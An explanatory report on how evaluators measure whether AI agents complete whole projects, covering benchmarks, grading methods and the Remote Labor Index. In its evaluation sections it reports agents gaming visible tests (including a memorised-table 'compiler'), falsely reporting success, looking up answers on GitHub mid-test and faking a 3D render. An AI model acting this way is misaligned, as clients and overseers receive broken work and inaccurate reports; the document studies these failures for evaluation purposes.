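# Measuring How Much of a Real Project AI Agents Complete on Their Own

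## What would it mean for an AI agent to complete most of a project?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a terminal, a web browser or a firm's ordering system. Companies sell agents for programming, data analysis and supply-chain work. These companies and outside commentators often say that agents now handle most stages of a project without people. Whether that is true depends heavily on what one counts. An agent could do some work in every stage of a hundred projects and never deliver one that the client would accept. It could also halve the working hours on projects but always need people to finish them.

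### The agent and the software around it

The language model is only one part of an agent. In Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary, the model is the part that takes text in, puts text out and stops. It keeps no memory from one call to the next. It can write a request to run a command, but some other program has to run the command and feed back the result. That surrounding software is the scaffold, which many developers call a harness. (Hugging Face reserves "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs the model, but notes that usage varies. The difference rarely matters for reading a score.)

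With both parts in place, the agent can work in a loop. *From Prompt to Process* (de Macedo, 2026) describes how coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do this. The agent takes an objective, plans, edits files, runs commands and tests, reads the results, and repeats until the job is finished. A logistics agent would run the same loop with other tools. It might look up stock, draft a purchase order, read the supplier's reply and adjust the order.

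The scaffold determines what the model sees at each step, when to retry and when to stop, so the same model can score quite differently in two scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. On SWE-bench Pro, a test in which agents resolve issues in real code repositories, Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 45.9% of the issues in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is about twice the spread between six leading models in the standard scaffold. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the model, at least among models of similar strength.

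This looks too strong as a general rule. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired the same benchmark and found that for open-weight models, which anyone can download, the choice of scaffold affected cost more than accuracy. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) suggests that the scaffold's effect varies by benchmark. On its measure of how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds, CORE-Bench Hard reached 0.85 and the web-browsing test OnlineMind2Web only 0.15, though the plausible range for the latter runs from almost zero to 0.58. Either way, a score measures a model and a scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also points out, so a firm that runs the model in its own scaffold is using a combination that the score doesn't cover.

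### Benchmarks and records of use

A benchmark is a set of tasks with fixed inputs and fixed criteria for success. Anthropic separates the transcript of a run, meaning everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, meaning the state of things afterwards. A flight-booking agent may end by announcing that it has booked the flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A benchmark can check the database. (How graders should check work that has no database behind it is a harder matter.)

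This control makes the tests less realistic. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of office and freelance work for the research group Epoch AI. In all three, the agent gets a single prompt and hands in one set of files, with no client to question and no feedback along the way. They expect progress on such tests to track real usefulness, but argue that even top scores would not imply that agents can do whole jobs. People would do less of the execution and more of the planning, delegating and checking.

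Deployment data are records of agents at work for real users. One analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. Such records include the vague requests and mid-task changes that benchmarks leave out. They also have limits, several of which Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges. The data cover only one company's models. For agents that customers build themselves, Anthropic can analyse single tool calls but cannot join them into sessions, and an agent that appears to run alone may have a human reviewing its work later. Users also choose which tasks to hand over, so a high success rate partly reflects their skill at picking suitable ones.

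### The stages of a project

A project lifecycle is the sequence of stages from finding out what the client wants to delivering, running and maintaining the result. Software engineers began to define such stages in response to the unmanageable projects of the 1960s (Wang, Li and colleagues, *Software Development Life Cycle Perspective*, 2025). A team first establishes the requirements, which are what the software should do and under which constraints. It then designs the components and their interfaces, implements them in code, tests the result against the requirements, deploys it to live use and maintains it as faults appear and needs change. Neither Wang and colleagues' paper nor *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has a separate stage for deployment. It should be separate when an agent does the work, because releasing software requires access to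 live systems and usually someone's permission. In practice, the stages don't follow a strict order, and Ge and colleagues stress that the activities can repeat and run at the same time.

For data analysis a usable standard is CRISP-DM, which a consortium of companies wrote in the late 1990s from its members' experience of real projects. Chapman, Clinton and colleagues (2000), in *CRISP-DM 1.0*, set out six phases:

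- Business understanding: turn the client's aim into a technical one. A shop that wants to sell more from its catalogue to existing customers might need a prediction of how many items each customer will buy, given three years of purchases, demographic details and the price.
- Data understanding: collect the data, explore them and check their quality.
- Data preparation: select, clean and merge the data into the set that the analyst will use.
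- Modelling: choose techniques, fit the models and test them.
- Evaluation: ask whether a model that looks good technically also serves the business aim.
- Deployment: put the result to use, as a written report or a live system, with a plan for monitoring and upkeep.

Analysts always move back and forth between the phases, and Chapman and colleagues add that in many cases the customer carries out the deployment.

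In logistics, the Association for Supply Chain Management publishes the Supply Chain Operations Reference (SCOR) model. *The SCOR Digital Standard (SCOR DS)* names seven processes. Orchestrate covers strategy, contracts, regulation and risk. Plan matches requirements to resources, Order handles the customer's purchase, Source procures and receives goods, and Transform makes, assembles or repairs them. Fulfill covers scheduling, picking, packing, shipping and invoicing, and Return brings goods back. In everyday terms, the work is planning, sourcing, scheduling, moving goods, and handling exceptions and returns. Exceptions, such as a late lorry or a damaged pallet, have no process of their own in SCOR because they can occur in any of the seven.

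Logistics fits the word "project" less well than the other two domains because customer demand is ongoing. ASCM says its SCOR model describes the activities in all phases of satisfying that demand. Anyone who claims that an agent completed a logistics project therefore has to specify where the project ended, such as at one shipment, one season's stock, or the opening of a warehouse.

Research on agents covers these stages unevenly. Of the 178 software benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed, about 61% test implementation, 5% requirements and 3% design. The best agent on Dan and colleagues' repaired benchmark resolved 99.4% of 642 tasks, but each task came with a written specification and needed no deployment. De Macedo lists the lack of benchmarks for the complete process as an open problem in the field.

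### Four readings of "handles most stages"

On the weakest reading, an agent completes most of a project if it does some work in most of the stages. This measure, stage coverage, counts even a draft that is rough or later thrown away. Surveys of tool use can easily produce high figures of this sort. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams in one software organisation, 32 of the 33 people who answered one questionnaire said that their agent could execute actions such as editing files or running commands. The question did not separate what a tool could do from what the respondent had used it for, and it did not cover how closely anyone supervised the tool.

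An agent can also cover every stage of a project and still produce a poor result. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research, some of them from idea to manuscript. They rightly recorded the stages covered, the level of autonomy and the points of human involvement as separate items. Only 38% of the systems came with the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

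Full completion is a much stricter measure. It is the share of projects in which every required part meets the required standard, so one broken part fails the whole project. If a client pays for a working shop website and gets one that cannot take payments, the agent has not usefully completed most of the project.

An employer may care more about hours replaced. If people would need H₀ hours to do the projects without the agent, and still spend H₁ hours with it, the share of hours replaced is (H₀ − H₁) / H₀. H₁ has to include the time people spend instructing the agent, checking its work and repairing it. The share can be negative when repairs take longer than doing the job by hand. Nobody directly observes H₀ on a project that used an agent, so evaluators have to estimate it or run comparable projects without one.

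The last reading is the unassisted share, which is how much of the work the agent does without intervention. An intervention is any point at which a person corrects, redirects, approves or takes over the work. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), on agents for chemistry, proposes a ratio for part of this, R = N(gate) / N(decision), where N(gate) is the number of points at which the workflow requires a human and N(decision) is the number of consequential decisions. The ratio leaves out unplanned interventions, so a full measure would add those to the numerator. Much published data lacks a denominator. For example, Anthropic found that interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session between August and December 2025, but the unassisted share can't be calculated without the number of decisions in a session.

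A single average would hide large differences between stages. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), an AI model for mathematics and search, nine core contributors rated the autonomy of agents in 11 kinds of task on a five-level scale. They rated experimentation and deployment at level four, where the agent plans and carries out work within limits that people set. They rated the design of model architectures and learning algorithms at level two. These ratings are the contributors' own judgements and are not based on a count of interventions.

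### An invented example

In an invented example, a firm runs ten software projects, each with the six stages above. Staff settle the requirements themselves, and the agent drafts something in each of the other five stages. The client accepts the agent's work on two projects with no human help after the requirements, and staff have to repair the other eight. The ten projects would take 1,000 hours of human work without the agent, and they take 550 with it, including all checking and repairs.

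| Reading | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stage coverage | 50 of 60 stages | 83% |
| Full completion | 2 of 10 projects | 20% |
| Hours replaced | (1,000 − 550) / 1,000 | 45% |
| Unassisted share | needs a log of interventions | unknown |

The firm's salespeople can advertise 83% and a critic can reply with 20%, and both figures are correct. The 20% covers only the work after staff hand over the requirements. If the requirements stage counts as part of the project, the agent completed none of the ten projects alone, and the critic could cite 0%.

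The other figures in the table don't determine the share of work the agent did unassisted. Two projects needed no help after the requirements, but in the other eight, staff may have stepped in once each or at every step. The 550 hours don't determine the share either, since an hour of review can include no corrections or forty. Suppose the ten projects involved 400 consequential decisions after the requirements stage. If people intervened in 60 of them, the agent did 85% of that work unassisted, and if they intervened in 240, it did 40%. Both counts are consistent with every other figure in the example.

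### Cheap stages that decide the outcome

Stage coverage gives each stage the same weight, so it does not accurately measure labour. Data scientists interviewed for *Leveraging Data Scientists and Business Expectations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) described one project in which preparing the data took up to six months and modelling took about a day, and another in which it was the other way round. An agent that took over the modelling would add one stage to the count in both projects, but it would save about a day's work in the first and months in the second.

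Weighting by hours fixes that problem but creates another, because the hours a stage takes are a poor guide to its consequences. In *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), practitioners attributed about 17% of their effort on a machine-learning project to understanding the problem and its requirements, compared with 18% to preparing the data and 16% to building the model. But they rated understanding the problem the most relevant and most complex of the seven phases. Everyone interviewed for *Why Data Science Projects Fail* (2023) also called it the most critical step.

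Each later stage takes this one's output as given, so Chapman and colleagues warn that a team which neglects this stage may produce "the right answers to the wrong questions". If a shop wants to stop losing customers to a rival but its analyst sets out to predict catalogue sales, the data can be clean and the predictions accurate, and the shop still will not know who is about to leave. An agent that did all of the later work in that project would be counted as replacing most of the hours, but the shop would have to pay for much of that work again once somebody noticed the mistake.

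Some steps that a project depends on take almost no time. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons Claude Code stops to consult its user, 12% of the stops were requests for missing credentials or access, and another 11% were requests for approval or confirmation before an action. Typing in a password takes a person a few seconds, too little to show on a timesheet, but an agent that has written and tested the software cannot release it without the password.

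## How do evaluators decide that a project is finished?

Evaluators may decide whether a project is finished by running automatic tests, inspecting the system the agent worked on, grading the work against a list of criteria, comparing it with a professional's work, or asking the person who would have to accept it. The same work can pass one of these checks and fail another.

### Hidden tests

Hidden tests are automatic checks of the finished work that the agent cannot see while working. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes. Each problem comes from an issue that the developers of an open-source Python project resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. Evaluators then run two groups of tests.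 The first fails on the old code and should pass if the agent has fixed the issue. The second, the regression tests, passed before the change and should still pass, which helps to show the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent solves the problem only if every test passes.

Automated tests are easy to rerun and apply the same standard to every agent. They catch code that doesn't work if someone has written a test for the part that fails. They usually don't detect missing documentation, clumsy code and other problems that are hard to write a test for.

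### Checks of the final state

Many business tasks leave their result in a database, so an evaluator can compare the database's final state with the state a correct run would have produced. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) lists several benchmarks that work this way. One is τ-bench, where the agent plays a customer-service worker under a written policy. Another, AppWorld, simulates nine everyday apps and also fails an agent for changes nobody requested, so an agent that makes the right payment but also a wrong one doesn't pass.

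These checks are useful because agents' own reports of success are unreliable. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent worked in business software for managing stock and orders. It almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, mediocre or wrong. The software raised an error at once for a misspelt field name, but it accepted bad business decisions, which only a check of the outcome exposed. In one case the agent made up a rule that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge, and wrote working code that followed it.

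The evaluator must know in advance which end states are acceptable. That is easy for a refund but much harder for a delivery plan with hundreds of reasonable solutions. A correct purchase order in the database also doesn't show whether the agent misled the supplier to get it.

### Rubrics, full completion and partial credit

When the work is a memo, a reply or an edited file, evaluators often use a rubric, a list of criteria for marking it. Koc and colleagues graded 90 of their 100 everyday tasks this way. In one, the agent has to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that establish the budget and the timing. One restaurant is open according to a saved listing, but according to an email, it is booked for a private event that evening. Across 846 attempts by 19 models, the agents chose the right restaurant 828 times, but only 220 attempts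 met all nine criteria. In 518 attempts, the agents failed solely because they did not name the required sources.

The agents got this task right 98% of the time if evaluators ignore the sources, and 26% of the time if they require them. The lower figure is the correct one for the task as set, because the request asked for sources, but it understates how often the result would have satisfied someone who only wanted dinner.

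Full completion is all or nothing, whereas partial credit is the share of tests, subtasks or rubric items that the work satisfies. Suppose that an attempt at the restaurant task meets every criterion except one about naming a source:

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 8 of 9 criteria | 89% |
| Full completion | one criterion missed | 0% |
| Partial credit, but zero if a source is missing | source missing | 0% |

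Nine attempts like this would average 89% partial credit, with none complete. Eight complete attempts and one that earned no credit would have the same average, so a client can't tell from average partial credit how many finished projects to expect.

The rule in the last row is a compromise that several benchmarks use. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, had more than 20 open-source maintainers, the people who look after a software project and decide which changes go in, write the criteria for the benchmark in *Introducing FrontierCode*. Some criteria are blockers, which cover faults that would stop a maintainer from accepting the change. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and solutions that pass every blocker get a weighted score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a rubric that covers behaviour, style and the project's own conventions.

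*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser version for a benchmark in which coding agents build or modify other agents. A run that doesn't start, takes too long or delivers nothing readable gets zero, and any other run can earn partial credit. The best coding agent averaged 31.6 out of 100 when it had to add features to existing agents. Because that average includes partial credit, it isn't the percentage of deliveries that were usable.

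A rubric also covers only what its writers foresaw. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) first tried detailed rubrics for each project in *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of paid freelance projects. They found that design work in particular could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of a professional standard.

### Comparison with a professional's work

Mazeika and colleagues had people compare whole deliverables. An evaluator reads the client's brief, opens the professional's files and the agent's files, and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The evaluator then records one of three grades, with reasons: the agent's work is worse than the professional's and the client would refuse it, it is as good and the client would accept it, or it is better and the client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive one of the two higher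 grades.

An evaluator who looks at the whole deliverable can notice a fault that nobody thought to put on a list, but the method is slow and relies on judgement. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because the evaluators rejected nearly all the work. The best agent at the time had an automation rate of 2.5%, and two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would still agree on about 95% of them. The rate of agreement on projects that at least one evaluator accepted would be more informative.

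The "reasonable client" is also imaginary. No client in the study had to pay for the agent's version or use it afterwards.

### Replacing the human judge

Human evaluation gets expensive as the number of models grows, so the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that developed the index with Scale AI, tried to automate it. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the experiment, which used an agent built on a leading model as the judge. The judge opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether the client would accept the evaluated agent's work.

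The researchers set the judge's strictness using work by four earlier agents, built on Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of this work overall, so the researchers chose a single threshold at which the judge accepted about the same share. They then used the same threshold to judge work by two newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.33%. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar overestimates.

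The judge still ranked the models in a similar order to the human evaluators, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 (1 means the rankings are identical, and about 0 means they are unrelated). A developer could therefore use such a judge to tell which of two models is better, but not how many projects either one completes. The gaps between models' scores are also unreliable. The judge put Opus 4.8 less than one point ahead of GPT-5.5, while the human evaluators put it two points ahead.

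Even a strong model is bad at judging deliverables because doing it properly takes many of the skills that went into making them. One project called for a floor plan and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking image, but had made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the image was supposed to show was misshapen and had no textures. To catch the fake, a judge has to open the 3D project in the right program, navigate it, inspect the geometry and know what a client would expect. The Center for AI Safety argues that operating such programs is among the things current agents do worst, so an automated judge has the same weaknesses as the agents it grades.

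This explanation is plausible, though it rests on an example, not a separate experiment. It would also help explain why the error appeared with the newer models, if the older ones mostly failed in obvious ways. A judge built on a still newer model may do better, but its builders would need new human grades to find out, and again for the next generation of models.

Automated judges seem to do better when each question is small. Koc and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to mark one short true-or-false criterion at a time, and its marks matched people's on 89.9% of 278 decisions. But errors add up when a task must meet every criterion to pass. A judge with an independent 10% chance of error on each criterion would make at least one mistake on 57% of tasks with eight criteria. The actual share may be lower, because errors could cluster in a few tasks, but Koc and colleagues did not compare grades for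 whole tasks.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers would merge

In software, a change is finished when a maintainer merges it into the project's main code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has twice compared this standard with automated tests.

The first study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), is now mainly of historical interest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken human developers 1.3 hours each on average. Its code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR staff then read 15 of the submissions closely and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three lacked adequate documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed,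 about a third of the time the original developer had spent on the whole job.

In METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) by five AI models. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

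On this adjusted scale, the models scored an average of 24 points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Some of the rejected changes were just untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the issue despite passing the tests.

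This result does not show that test scores always overstate maintainer acceptance by the same amount. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a change after review, and METR expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is several generations old by December 2026. METR also found that maintainer acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was small and uncertain among models that were the best available when released. The best agent's 99.4% score on the repaired SWE-bench Pro is also a test result, so nobody can infer from it how many of those changes a maintainer would accept.

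Acceptance is also a noisy standard. Maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had previously merged. A reviewer can also miss a rare bug that a good test would catch, and a client who doesn't read code is likely to miss more.

### Flawed tests and leaked answers

Sometimes the agent's work is fine and the test is wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

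- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that the problem description did not require. For one problem the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct fix with a differently named function fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three.
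- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI picked problems that its model tended to fail, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would have scored about 84% at most. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so a gain of another point or two could mean very little.

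Leaked answers, by contrast, inflate scores. SWE-bench problems come from public code that many companies use to train their models, so a model may have already seen the solution, which is called contamination. To check for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce specific details of some human-written fixes. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's identification number.

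The two faults can also combine. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced that parameter. An equally good programmer who didn't know this would probably have failed.

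OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, and withdraws OpenAI's recommendation. Some of the errors could help the agents. For 9.4% of the tasks, the problem engineers chose most often was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

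An agent may also find the answer during the test. In several runs of METR's 2025 study, the agent looked up the human developer's solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private to help prevent this.

### Agents that build for the visible examples

Clients usually explain what they want with a few examples, and developers usually give a coding agent some tests to run as it works. The agent may then produce software that handles those cases and little else.

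Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this on 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run a set of visible tests, each of which covers one feature. Hidden tests then combined the same features. For a database, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows, and a hidden test does both in one query. The written specification requires all of it, so a program that really meets the specification passes both sets. The measure is the difference in pass rates:

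gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. For programs whose reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points. For those with more than 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, because a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps. Letting the agents work longer did not reliably close the gaps.

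Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which means gaming the measure of success. The term clearly fits some programs, such as one agent's "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. It seems too strong for the rest, because an agent can also try honestly and build parts that don't work together. The product is broken in both cases, so the difference hardly matters to the client.

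The drop can be even larger with fewer examples. In the AgentSWE benchmark, Wang and colleagues gave each coding agent a written requirement and two example cases, then tested the result on six hidden cases. Some of the agents that had to build a new system from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases, but their systems averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. Part of this drop comes from hidden cases that test requirements included in the written text but not covered by the examples. Some of the delivered programs looked complete but did no real work when run. A client who tried only the two examples would probably have accepted many of these systems.

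Hiding the final tests keeps agents from building just to pass them, but it doesn't guarantee that they deliver the right thing. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports on agents that had to write a software library, which is code for other programs to use. When the agents could check their work against the final tests, they put the tested behaviour straight into a throwaway demo and either left the library unused or did not build it. Without access to those tests, they built too little of the library.

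### Success once and success every time

An agent that completes a task once may fail it on another attempt, because language models choose their output partly at random. Koc and colleagues ran each task three times for every combination of model, scaffold and effort setting. On average, a single attempt passed 42.9% of the time. At least one of the three attempts passed in 59.9% of cases, and all three passed in 26.5%.

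If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and every time with probability pᵏ. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. If it had that same chance on every task, it would succeed at least once in three attempts 95% of the time, and all three times only 24% of the time. In fact, it succeeded at least once on 75.1% of tasks and all three times on 48.8%. So it completes some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. This helps users who can learn which tasks it completes reliably, but it also means that rerunning a failed task helps less than one might hope.

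Success in at least one of three attempts is a sensible measure if someone can easily pick out the good result, as a programmer with reliable tests can. For unattended work, such as ordering stock every night, success in every attempt is much closer to what the firm needs. Some of the measured inconsistency may come from the grading, since an automated judge can mark the same answer differently on different days.

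Better models have not solved this problem. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers 15 agents on two benchmarks and measures whether they behave consistently across runs, cope with small disturbances, fail predictably and respect safety limits. According to Princeton's *Key Findings*, accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model development, but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on structured tasks and almost none on open-ended ones. Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a general trend, but most real projects are closer to open-ended tasks.

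## How often do agents deliver a complete commissioned project?

In November 2026, the best AI agent produced work that a client would accept on 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, up from 2.5% for the best agent a year earlier. The index comes closest to directly measuring full completion, because each project is a whole piece of work with a price and a professional's version for comparison. But the agents start from a complete brief prepared by someone else, and their work ends when they hand over the files.

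### The projects in the index

The index contains 240 projects worth about $144,000 in total. Most come from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers there and bought 550 samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They discarded more than half of the samples as unsuitable and added some projects from other sources.

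The projects fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio, architecture, games, websites and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, a folder of input files and the deliverable the professional produced. One client supplied a spreadsheet of data from the World Happiness Report and wanted an interactive dashboard, with a map shaded by each country's score and a second chart linked to the map. Another supplied five images of a pair of earbuds and wanted 3D models and five short animations.

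The freelancers reported a median of 11.5 hours per project. The mean is 28.9 hours because a few projects took hundreds of hours. Prices are similarly skewed, with a median of $200 and a mean of $633. The freelancers reported their hours from memory, but Brand and Burnham find the figures fairly believable because they correlate well with what the freelancers earned.

Three evaluators grade each project on the three-point scale described earlier, and the majority decides whether it counts towards the automation rate. Evaluations in the first round took 11.4 minutes on average. Mazeika and colleagues then rechecked every deliverable that the evaluators had accepted. Two of the researchers also judged work from 50 random projects and found that the evaluators had not wrongly rejected any of it.

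Those checks date from when most of the work had glaring faults. Mazeika and colleagues expected judging to take longer, and evaluators to agree less, as agents improved. They asked evaluators to spend at most 20 minutes on a project. That's enough to spot an empty file but may be too little to find a subtle error in a floor plan that took a professional 22 hours. If the limit hasn't changed, the recent scores could be somewhat too high.

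### Automation measured in money

The automation rate gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $5,000 animation, so Mazeika and colleagues also add up the prices of the projects that an agent completes. Manus, the best agent in the first round, completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth only $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value. Their average price was about $290, less than half the average for all projects.

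Another measure, autoflation, is the percentage by which the cost of the whole set of projects would fall if clients always used the cheapest acceptable method:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(cost(H), minⱼ cost(AIⱼ)) / Σ cost(H)

Here cost(H) is the price of the professional's work, cost(AIⱼ) is the cost of running agent j, and both sums run over all the projects. If an agent's work is unacceptable, its cost counts as infinite, so the formula uses the cost of another agent or the professional instead.

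Take an invented set of three projects and two agents:

| Project | Professional | Agent A | Agent B | Cheapest acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $100 | $10 | rejected | $10 |
| Dashboard | $300 | rejected | $40 | $40 |
| Product animation | $1,600 | rejected | rejected | $1,600 |
| Total | $2,000 | | | $1,650 |

Autoflation is 17.5% (1 − 1,650 / 2,000), although each agent has an automation rate of 33% and together they complete two of the three projects. If agent A also completed the animation for $150, its automation rate would double to 67%. Autoflation would rise to 90%, because the animation accounts for most of the original $2,000 cost.

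The formula leaves out the potentially large costs to clients of rejected attempts and of checking which deliverables are good enough. If every attempt costs $100 and a client tries an agent on every project, then at an automation rate of 15.8% the client would spend about $630 on attempts for each accepted deliverable, roughly the average price of hiring the professional. At 41.3%, the client would spend about $240. A client who could predict which projects the agent would complete would save much more.

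### The rise from 2.5% to 41.3%

The best score has risen quickly, and more than half of the gain came after July 2026:

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

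(The last column gives the whole number of projects that best fits each percentage.)

In the first round, all six agents scored between 0.8% and 2.5%. According to evaluators' written reasons, 45.6% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files; some had more than one of these problems. One agent handed in eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. The few successes were mostly sound effects, audio mixing, logos and advertisements, along with some reports and data visualisations.

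By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety had tested Claude Fable 5 alongside GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects, nearly twice as many as Opus 4.8. Some news reports give 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that American export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%, so the interruption made little difference.

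The work also improved in ways that the automation rate doesn't capture. One client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier agents, but its prongs were crude, and the Center for AI Safety judged that a client wouldn't accept it. The same was true of the other two Fable 5 deliverables that the center displayed, an advertisement for a tree-care firm and a redesigned bathroom.

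Opus 5.5 led the October 2026 leaderboard from Scale AI's Scale Labs with 21.25%, one project ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%. Fable 5.1 followed with 17.92%. A month later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the new model, nearly twice that of Opus 5.5.

That jump is too large to be chance. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the margin of error on 41.3% would be about six points either way. Even at the top of that range, the best agent would fail to deliver most projects. The score rests on one deliverable per project, so it doesn't show how often Fable 5.2 would succeed on a second try at the same job.

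### Better models or better conditions?

Between the first round and July 2026, the evaluators also gave the agents much better working conditions:

| Condition | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | one hour by default | 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Scaffold | the agent product itself, or a general research scaffold | Claude Code or Codex, plus a tool for operating graphical programs |
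| Software | little of it installed in advance | over 30 professional applications |
| Review before delivery | left to the agent | a separate critic agent |

In the early tests, agents spent an average of $2.34 on projects for which clients had paid hundreds of dollars, and they had an hour to install and learn whatever software they needed. Brand and Burnham suspected that, because of these poor conditions, the first scores understated what the models could do.

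The critic agent is part of what the Center for AI Safety calls a worker-critic loop. One agent does the work, and the critic opens the files, takes screenshots, compares everything with the brief and lists the faults, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises its work, and this repeats until the critic approves it or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety added the loop because agents tend to overrate their own work, and found that it improved results. No person takes part, so this still counts as unassisted work. The critic probably can't catch every fault, since an AI judge badly overrated the same kind of deliverable.

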